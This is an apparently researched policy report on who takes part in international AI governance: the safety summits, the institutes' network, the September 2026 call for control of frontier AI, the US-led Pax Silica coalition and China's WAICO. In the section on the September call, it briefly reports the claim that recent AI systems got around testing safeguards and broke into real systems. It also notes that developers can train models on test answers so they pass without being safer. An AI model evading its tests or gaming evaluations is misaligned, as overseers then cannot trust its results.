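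Sunak invited China to only the first day of the two-day summit. That day, ministers and officials from every delegation, including a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, met and signed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met without China and agreed on a further statement about testing new models for safety. Excluding China had a practical purpose as well as a political one, because most of the companies whose models the leaders had in mind were American and would have been very unlikely to offer early access to a group that included China.

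### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain kept the same format for the second summit, in May 2024. The smaller group of leaders met by video and signed the Seoul Declaration. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement, which was more specific than Bletchley's about the thresholds at which risks become severe. In the summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies promised to publish what they would do as their models became more dangerous. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed them, although its government had not endorsed this duty.

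France opened the Paris summit of February 2025 to more than 90 countries and added subjects such as the future of work. About 60 countries and regional bodies, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the statement was not clear enough on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long term", which Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* interpreted as a jibe at China.

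In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including all three governments that had previously disagreed, endorsed a declaration of voluntary aims.

| Text | Signatories | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley leaders' statement on testing | 10 countries and the EU | Not in the group | Agreed | Agreed |
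| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not in the group | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and bodies | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Beijing seems to sign texts about sharing the benefits of AI more readily than texts about thresholds and testing, although it also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was about risk. Washington's behaviour changed just as much after a new president took office. Neither government gave up anything by signing, so readers can infer little about their intentions from their signatures. Summits are still useful for finding out which subjects a rival is willing to discuss.

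By mid-2026 these meetings were competing with many others. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which the G7 hosted the heads of AI companies at Évian, the UN brought all 193 members to Geneva for a first global dialogue on AI governance, and China prepared its own World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

### A network with ten members and no door

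The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network of safety institutes at the Seoul summit. Its expected members were the ten countries and the EU that had signed the leaders' declaration. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an American announcement in September 2024 confirmed Kenya as a member and left out Germany and Italy, which now take part only through the EU. Membership did not require an institute, since Australia, France and Kenya had not yet announced one.

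The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) set out four tasks: research on the risks of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement has no rule on how another country could join. The think tank IAPS, writing just before the meeting, found no formal procedure for deciding eligibility or anything else, and thought the network was better described as a gathering than an organisation.

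The network's ten members of 2024 were still its only members in mid-2026, although India had set up a safety institute in early 2025. The network has no admission procedure, so an outsider has nowhere to apply, and a member that objects to a candidate never has to say so. This suits a small group that wants to avoid an open quarrel about China, but it also leaves out India, to which the same objections hardly apply.

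In San Francisco, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the findings of the first joint test. Several institutes had run the same evaluations on Llama 3.1, a model by the American company Meta, to see whether separate teams would get the same results. The evaluations covered academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. Later exercises, in 2025, covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Llama 3.1 is an open model, so a Chinese laboratory could have downloaded it and run similar tests that week. Keeping China out of the first exercise therefore protected only the institutes' working methods and their relations with each other.

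In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that Britain became coordinator and that the members would focus on the science of measuring what AI systems can do. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

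The network finished its first guide to good practice in mid-2026, around a meeting in Seoul. The guide advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, keep results comparable and draw out everything a model can do, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Because the guide is public, a Chinese evaluator can follow it. As at CERN, outsiders get the results but have no influence over the work. The network's change of purpose also weakens the case against admitting China, since it is harder to argue that a country poses a security risk in a group that mainly discusses how to score tests.

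### China's counterpart

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under government ministries. It mainly represents China in discussions abroad and connects its members' existing work. Unlike AISI, it is not a government testing agency. China regulates its developers through other bodies, above all the Cyberspace Administration, which requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security.

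Admitting China to the network of safety institutes is difficult because the members are government offices, and a coalition of Chinese universities and laboratories cannot commit the government to anything. The Cyberspace Administration could, but it also runs China's internet censorship, and few members would want it as a partner.

IAPS suggests admitting particular Chinese individuals, university centres and safety research groups as associates or observers. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares, so they would need strong computer security. Associates would join working groups and see selected material, and observers would join individual projects. This would bring in Chinese expertise without a formal decision on whether to admit the Chinese state. Members should still assume that whatever they give a Chinese university could reach the Chinese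 government, which has considerable power over universities.

Chinese and Western scientists already meet outside these institutions. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, some of them called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. China nominated an expert to the panel advising on the international scientific report that the summit commissioned. American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 20 September 2026, days before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, economic officials from the two countries discussed creating a channel for AI concerns, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

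GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic dangers while they compete over chips and supply chains. If so, the two governments may not need a common organisation to work on those dangers. A bilateral channel does nothing for third countries, though, and either side can close it during an unrelated dispute.

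### What a rival can safely see

A country that shares safety research with a rival also protects itself, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm other countries too. Suppose an accident would do 500 units of harm to the network's members, and sharing a testing method lowers its yearly probability from 4% to 3%. Sharing then prevents an expected 0.01 × 500 = 5 units of harm to the members each year, even if China offers nothing in return. They should share the method unless it helps China's AI industry or armed forces in ways that do them more than 5 units of harm a year.

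People who disagree about sharing mostly disagree about that last cost. Some safety work is itself dual-use. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to coax its best performance out of it, and the same techniques can make a model more useful for ordinary work or for attacks. The risks also differ a great deal with the type of information. IAPS and the Canadian safety institute, whose argument AISI summarises, give enough examples for a rough ranking. The last column is one way of applying them:

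| What an institute could share | What could go wrong | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| How it is organised, what counts as an AI incident, which abilities to test for | Very little | Anyone, including Chinese institutions |
| General testing software and rules for scoring | Little | Anyone |
| Results for individual models | Companies may stop cooperating, and some results affect national security | Network members, with a public summary |
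| A model's architecture, techniques for drawing out its abilities | Others could build stronger systems | The institute testing the model |
| Test questions about weapons or hacking, ways around a model's safeguards | Direct misuse, and developers could train on the questions | Governments that already share intelligence |

A developer that obtains a safety test can train its model on the answers, and the model will then pass without being any safer. The Canadian institute therefore wants evaluators to disclose what they tested and how, but to withhold the sensitive data. This would be good practice even among allies.

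Companies' cooperation is probably the most valuable thing the network could lose. The American institute told CSIS in 2024 that all the leading developers had promised to work with it on testing, but these arrangements were voluntary. A company that suspected its results would end up in Beijing could stop taking part. Shared testing with China would therefore have to exclude unreleased Western models.

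There is a way to do that. Each side could run an agreed type of test on its own models at home and exchange only the scores. To check that their methods match, both could first test the same open model. Suppose each draws 500 questions at random from a large common pool and the model gets about 60% right. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3.1 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, while a gap of 10 would mean that the teams were doing something differently. Agreement on an open model would let each side interpret the other's numbers, which neither can do now, though it would not prove that either was honest about its secret models.

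A wider group can also be limited to certain subjects. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* considers a group built around the United States and China, with the other Seoul signatories as possible members. The paper rates this group high on expertise and medium on both speed and legitimacy, and would assign it trust-building work such as planning responses to AI incidents. It would have like-minded states set safety thresholds for frontier models, because those depend on how much risk a society will accept, and would leave standards that help systems work together to a global body.

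### Choosing participants by published criteria

Letting the host choose the guests made the summits easy to organise but inconsistent. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* proposes published criteria for invitations. It dates from shortly before the Paris summit, and a version appeared in January 2026. Its thirty contributors, not all of whom endorse every recommendation, include researchers at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions.

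The summits would have two tracks. The first would deal with the governance of advanced AI and admit states according to four criteria:

- their AI capabilities
- their jurisdiction over companies that develop the most advanced systems
- their concentration of expert talent
- their existing or planned regulation

This yields sixteen participants: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They would choose the hosts and set the agenda for their track, and periodically review the criteria. Leading companies could attend as observers. The host could invite a much wider range of countries to the second track, on using AI in the public interest.

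The list includes seven participants from outside the network of institutes, including China and India, but omits Kenya, a network member. The proposal warns that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China might feel excluded and lose interest. China qualifies under the four criteria because it has leading developers and regulates them.

But the criteria alone don't determine the list. The proposal sets no minimum scores or weights, and a state may not need to meet all four. Israel, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia were at Bletchley and could each argue for inclusion on grounds of talent or computing power. Including Spain but not Switzerland was a judgment call. The selection is easier to defend than a host's guest list, but governments would still lobby over it.

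No country in Africa or Latin America is on the list. A poor state cannot create a leading AI company by passing a law, so a capability test has much the same effect as excluding it. The second track gives such a state a voice on the benefits of AI but not on the rules for the most dangerous systems, even though their failures could harm it too.

Choosing members by AI capability makes sense for a body that negotiates, since a deal about frontier models would achieve little without the governments that can regulate their developers. It would work poorly for a consortium that distributes technology, because the most capable states need that help least and the criteria don't cover how they would use it.

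### The September 2026 call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatures covered 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The text says that recent AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

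Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). For now such a body is only an ambition, as the call is not binding, does not create an agency and leaves the thresholds undefined (Hindustan Times, 2026).

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, as well as Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which a values test would probably have kept out. All of them could sign because the text calls only for conduct, such as testing and reporting. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported it because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A UN proposal needs votes from every region, and this group can ask for them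 more credibly than the G7 could.

The absentees matter more for enforcement. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch. Only eight of the sixteen participants on the summit proposal's list signed, and only five of the network's ten members. Without the United States and China, the signatories have less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The 20 countries have roughly 6% of the world's people and 15% of its economic output, short of the 20% of each that some campaigners would require before a coalition restricts trade.

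None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed either. If the new institution had to refer violations to the Council, as the IAEA does, any of the five could veto action against itself or a friendly state. The signatories could try to bypass the Council and persuade the General Assembly to set up a weaker body that would publish standards and collect incident reports, but that body could not make an American or Chinese company admit inspectors. Just before the launch, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

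The coalition has some influence of its own. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the EU can set conditions for selling AI in its market. Most AI companies would rather pass an independent test than lose Germany, Spain and Canada as customers. But these tools have much less effect on models that aren't for sale, such as one that a company uses only inside its own laboratory or that a government builds for its armed forces.

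Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted about France that not signing does not always mean opposition. On 9 November President Macron launched his own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain signed it with France, and all five had signed the September text. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. This linked the coalition to American developers whose own government had stayed out, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion. Google, Meta and China did not sign, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

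The signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They also want the renamed network of institutes to help make testing methods available to countries in different regions. A Chinese institute will be able to use the repository without signing anything, but the repository will contain little information about Chinese models unless Beijing or a Chinese company agrees to contribute.

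## Pax Silica: a coalition led by the United States

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, in December 2025 with almost no written terms of entry. In January of that year, the Commerce Department had sorted every country into one of three tiers for access to AI chips and published the terms for each, but it withdrew the rule four months later. The safety institutes also never published a way to join their network.

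### Three tiers for chips

The Biden administration issued the rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a week before it left office. Companies in the top tier, the United States and 18 close allies such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost without limit. States under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, formed the bottom tier and stayed cut off. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips until the end of 2027.

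There were several ways around the cap:

- A government could double it by signing an agreement that brought its export controls and technology security into line with Washington's.
- A company that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance, up to about 320,000 chips over two years.
- Cloud companies from the top tier could build abroad under a single authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside them.
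- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count.

The first two were governance preconditions, but meeting them did not move a country into the top tier, because Washington had limited that tier to a list of 18 allies. India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the middle tier. The rule also divided the European Union, with Germany in the top tier and Poland below it. The cap would have slowed a country's frontier work but not prevented it. Running continuously, 50,000 H100s could reach MacAskill's proposed training limit in about 230 days.

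The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the rule would have burdened American firms and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. President Trump was touring Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates that week, and all three were middle-tier countries that wanted chips. One merit of the published tiers was that a government could look up where it stood and what would improve its position. Without them, each government had to bargain with Washington individually.

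### What the signatories promise

Pax Silica is the project of Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, who had written a book about the technology rivalry with China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes how the United States was already using export controls, investment bans, subsidies and mining agreements to reorder the chip supply chain. The coalition added to these measures. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the founding text in Washington on 12 December 2025.

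The text, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), takes up about a page. Signatories say they will:

- encourage partnerships along the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to data centres and frontier models
- reduce excessive dependence on some suppliers and turn to reliable ones that are committed to fair market practices
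- cooperate in enforcing their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control" over sensitive technology
- "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology

The text sets no budget, deadline or inspections, and it is not a treaty, as Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains to Philippine companies.

The declaration sets no criteria for membership. It does not define "trusted partners" or mention democracy, human rights, peaceful use or the safety of AI systems. The closest it comes to a criterion is its phrase about fair market practices, which applies to suppliers. It also has no rules for voting on applicants, suspending a member or leaving. A later copy, the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, differs from the founders' text only in a phrase about investment security, which suggests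 that newcomers sign nearly the same text as the founders.

In practice the United States decides who joins. A briefing note released by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, records that Helberg convened the founding summit. The governments it lists as invited include the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which attended but signed only later. In January 2026 the American ambassador to India, Sergio Gor, announced that India "will be invited" to join as a full member the following month, IBTimes UK reported in *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. Gor did not say that the other signatories had voted on it. This is close to the US-led arrangement that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expected for a joint AI project.

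### From seven signatories to 27

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India, the Philippines, Sweden, Finland, Greece and Norway followed by early summer. Norway's trade minister hoped that joining would give companies better access to advanced technology, according to the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026).

The largest group joined around a second summit in Washington on 25 June. The new signatories included Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama, and the European Commission signed for the EU. Reports from that week give totals between 22 and 25 signatories. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American think tank, counts 25 by August, and by November there were 27.

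At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Its signatories support pro-growth regulation, joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and private investment in data centres. They also declare shared values of "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law". This is closer to a values test than anything in the founding declaration, although signing the joint statement brings a country less than signing the declaration. Estonia signed only the joint statement and became an "observer state", according to *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Pax Silica therefore has a lower tier, but no published rule on how a country moves out of it.

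On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. As Tseng (2026) reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. "Sensitive technologies" covers anything that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if they stole or acquired it. The signatories also want to coordinate against economic coercion and supply disruptions.

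The State Department has proposed five working groups to carry this out, covering pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in important industries, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains, and AI security and resilience.

| Text | Date | Signatories | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 27 by November 2026 | Cooperate on AI supply chains and depend less on unreliable suppliers |
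| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 | Favour light regulation, joint research and private investment |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together |

The ten are the seven founders and three governments that joined within a few months. None of the members that joined in June signed, and these include the EU and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, whose technology is exactly the kind the pact is meant to keep out of hostile hands. An inner group seems to be forming, and joining early seems to matter more for getting into it than importance to the supply chain. Five of the ten (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the middle tier for chips less than two years earlier.

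### Monarchies, Taiwan and the missing neighbours

Pax Silica includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies, and Kazakhstan, whose government is authoritarian. Some supporters nevertheless describe it as a group of free countries. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, welcomed the chance to lead "together with other democratic countries". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes AI in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) as a technology created by free societies and spread by their coalitions.

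Helberg, by contrast, told Jewish Insider in February 2026 that Israel and Qatar had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". The outlet quoted the remark again in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Fedasiuk, who also uses the phrase "coalition of capabilities", says the Gulf states contribute energy and capital, Japan specialty chemicals, South Korea fast memory, the Netherlands the machines that print chips, and Australia and the Nordic countries minerals.

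Taiwan has not signed the declaration, although the members depend on its chip factories. Instead, its representative office in Washington and the American Institute in Taiwan, which acts as an unofficial US embassy, issued a joint statement in which Taiwan endorsed the declaration and said it intended to cooperate with the signatories. This lets Taiwan take part without asking the other governments to treat it as a state, much as its separate agreement on nuclear inspections does. But if the members later agree on something that affects its factories, Taiwan cannot appeal to its standing as a signatory.

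An important place in the supply chain is not enough to get a country into Pax Silica. China refines most of the world's critical minerals, but the group's purpose is to reduce dependence on China. Malaysia handles 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, but has stayed out because it wants to buy chips from both Nvidia and its Chinese rival Huawei, according to *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026). Indonesia has nickel and silica sand but has also not signed. None of the three seems willing to side with Washington on supply chains.

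Canada's absence is harder to explain. Canada has minerals, leading AI researchers and a place in the old top tier, yet in mid-2026 it was outside the group, as was Mexico. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean's assessment for the think tank ORF America, reports that the group has been criticized for inconsistent membership because of these absences. Neither Washington nor Ottawa has given a clear public reason for Canada's. Relations between them were poor, and Canada may not have wanted to join, so its absence is only weak evidence about how the United States chooses members.

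Pax Silica members also do not have to agree with the United States about AI. At the June summit, Combs reported, Helberg argued that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". Three months later, at least eight Pax Silica countries, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed the call for mandatory testing of frontier models, which the United States did not sign. The United States did not expel them, and the Pax Silica declaration gave it no grounds to do so.

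Peaceful conduct appears to count for very little in admission. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, and India built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no clause in the declaration covers such conduct. The San Francisco text is about the hostility of outsiders, which the members judge themselves. These loose entry terms have a reasonable defence. Signing does not give a state any chips or model weights, so the United States can admit a government and still refuse it a particular export, much as Intelsat did with rocket technology.

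The stricter conditions apply to chip supplies. Helberg said in January that partners, including those in the Gulf, would have to "implement very specific, pretty strict standards", according to MEXC's *US will 'trust but verify' in Pax Silica AI coalition* (2026). The declaration contains no such standards, so Washington must be attaching them to individual deals. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, as Middle East AI News reported in *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Continuous tracking would be more informative than occasional audits, and other members could copy it. But only the recipients would be inspected, whereas Chips for Peace would also have bound the supplier.

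On the day ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Washington wrote the rule alone, and it will require data centre operators in Singapore or the Gulf to screen their customers.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Access to American AI is the main benefit the coalition can offer most members. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht interprets the original offer as a trade in which allies could use and take part in American software and AI infrastructure, and the United States would get access to their chipmaking, minerals and advanced production. Six months after the launch, Washington showed how quickly it could withdraw access to American AI.

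On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, late that night and kept its older models running. About 200 institutions in the 15 partner countries had been using an earlier version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

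The government worried that users could bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers the order the first known use of American export controls of this kind. Access returned on 1 July.

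An emergency stop can also protect allies, since criminals might have used the model to attack Japanese or British power grids. Helberg defended Washington's caution on these grounds, saying that it did not want friends and partners to be "attacked or compromised in unintended ways". But the order restricted access by nationality. It excluded a British engineer defending a hospital's network along with a Chinese military hacker, but not an American criminal. It made no exception for founding members of Pax Silica, even though the declaration lists frontier models among the technologies on which members should work together.

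Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models critical infrastructure that they needed to control better (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reported calls for AI sovereignty from French and Dutch politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders. In South Korea, another founding member, *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reported that allies were realising they needed their own capabilities.

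Yet the EU, Germany and the Netherlands signed the Pax Silica Declaration thirteen days after the order, while it was still in force. They may have judged that they would be listened to more next time as members. It is at least as likely that they signed because they had nothing to lose. When journalists at the summit asked about the restrictions, a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding". A government deciding whether to rely on American models should take this seriously as a description of the terms.

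### What access is worth if one state can end it

Some invented numbers show how a risk of suspension changes the value of membership. Suppose a government values a year's use of the best American model at 10, and a year's use of an open model on its own computers at 7. If it relies on the American model and loses it, the year is worth only 2, because services fail while staff switch to something else. If c is the yearly chance of a cut-off, relying on the American model is worth

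10 × (1 − c) + 2c = 10 − 8c

This is more than 7 if c is below 37.5%. If open models improve until they are worth 9, the government should accept a risk of no more than 12.5%. So the smaller the frontier premium, the more reliable the supplier has to be.

The government could also keep an open model ready as a backup. If that costs 0.5 a year and raises the value of an interrupted year from 2 to 6, relying on the American model is worth 9.5 − 4c, which exceeds 7 if c is below 62.5%. A backup therefore makes it safer to depend on Washington. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so even a loyal member has a good reason to keep Chinese AI in its systems, a practice Pax Silica is supposed to discourage.

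Members have some power to retaliate against a cut-off, because the United States needs Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. But a government or company can switch off a hosted model within hours, whereas a chip factory can keep running for some time on the machines and materials it already has. An ally that retaliated would also lose one of its largest customers. The threat of retaliation is therefore more useful for negotiating terms beforehand than in a crisis.

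Washington could offer better terms without a treaty as elaborate as MacAskill's. It could promise to consult members before suspending a model, to treat them differently from embargoed states, and to restore access once a published condition was met, and it could let trusted institutions keep defensive tools during an emergency. The San Francisco signatories plan to coordinate against economic coercion, and after June a member might ask whether that includes coercion by another member. Until the United States accepts some limit of this kind, membership mainly gives a government good relations with US decision-makers, which are useful but can end after an election or a tariff dispute.

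### Pressure to choose

The terms have also changed since states signed. At a Hudson Institute event in January 2026, Helberg said he was not interested in a "purity test" on members' dealings with China, because anyone who applied one would "quickly run out of friends". Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) reports that in May the administration assured Singapore that joining did not require it to choose between the United States and China.

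By August the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI statement that membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters saw the draft after Kazakhstan had also joined China's rival organisation, and an American official told the agency that countries "can't have it both ways". According to the Reuters report published by TechCentral, the agency could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change it first, though Caixin Global writes that Singapore received one.

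Exclusivity makes sense for Washington if members share something they could pass on to Beijing, but so far they share little of that kind. The new rule would ask a government to give up a real option in return for a declaration that guarantees nothing, and it would be difficult to enforce. A state can decline to join a Chinese organisation while its companies rely heavily on downloaded Chinese models. Singapore could not ban these models without hollowing out its economy, according to Caixin Global. Ian Bremmer, the political scientist, calls Pax Silica good and overdue in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), but doubts that governments should stake their future on one president's policies, which may not last. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) similarly cites experts who say erratic export controls are hurting the American effort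 to sell AI abroad.

China objects to the coalition as such. The day after the San Francisco signing, its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI a shared asset of humanity and said there should be no "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". The charge of exclusivity is fair, but ideology is a weak description of what unites a group that includes Qatar and Kazakhstan. China is also less open than its statement suggests. It has used its near-monopolies on critical minerals as a weapon in the tariff war, and Reuters reported in August that it was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. For a government that distrusts Washington after June, Beijing is not an obviously safer supplier, except of models the government has already downloaded.

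The coalition has not stopped the two powers from talking. Days after the signing, Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the talks there to cover ways of warning each other about safety problems and sharing methods for testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.)

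### Results so far

Helberg's best evidence of success is diplomatic. Israel and Qatar signed the same text despite their hostility, and in June the United States, Israel and the United Arab Emirates held their first three-way economic dialogue. Fedasiuk is too generous in calling this a kind of fast-tracked normalisation, since belonging to Intelsat together did not reconcile Israel with Syria and Iraq.

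The coalition has produced few practical results. One project, Pax Pass, is meant to speed up shipments of AI-related goods through Panama by checking cargo in advance. The US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* offers about $50 million for it, and only American companies, non-profits and universities can apply. The department's *Questions and Answers* for applicants limits the work to a list of countries and economies, but Bean notes that the second phase covers Indonesia, a non-member, so the money isn't strictly a reward for signing. Other plans include a training programme with Stanford University, an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect its minerals, and an investment fund.

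The Philippines is to host the first industrial site, a 1,620-hectare hub for advanced electronics in New Clark City, north of Manila. It signed the declaration but by mid-November had not signed the framework agreement for the hub, though its Board of Investments expected the signing before the end of the year. Critics say that the project would damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg joined them in November, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Protesters had marched against Pax Silica in Manila in August. Part of their objection is that their own government could accept the terms of membership without first consulting the people who live on the land.

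Chip plants and mines take years to build, so Pax Silica, which is less than a year old, could hardly have changed the world's supply chains yet. Bean suggests a fairer standard for the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026: concrete investments, contracts to buy particular minerals, work started on particular sites, or money in the American budget. A new declaration and five proposed working groups do not meet that standard.

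## WAICO: China's organisation, open to any state

Any state can join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Many people see it as a competitor to Pax Silica, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, but China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, almost five months before the United States launched that coalition. Li's plan offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

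### From a speech to a treaty

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in the presence of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. The next day President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Guterres told the same audience that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

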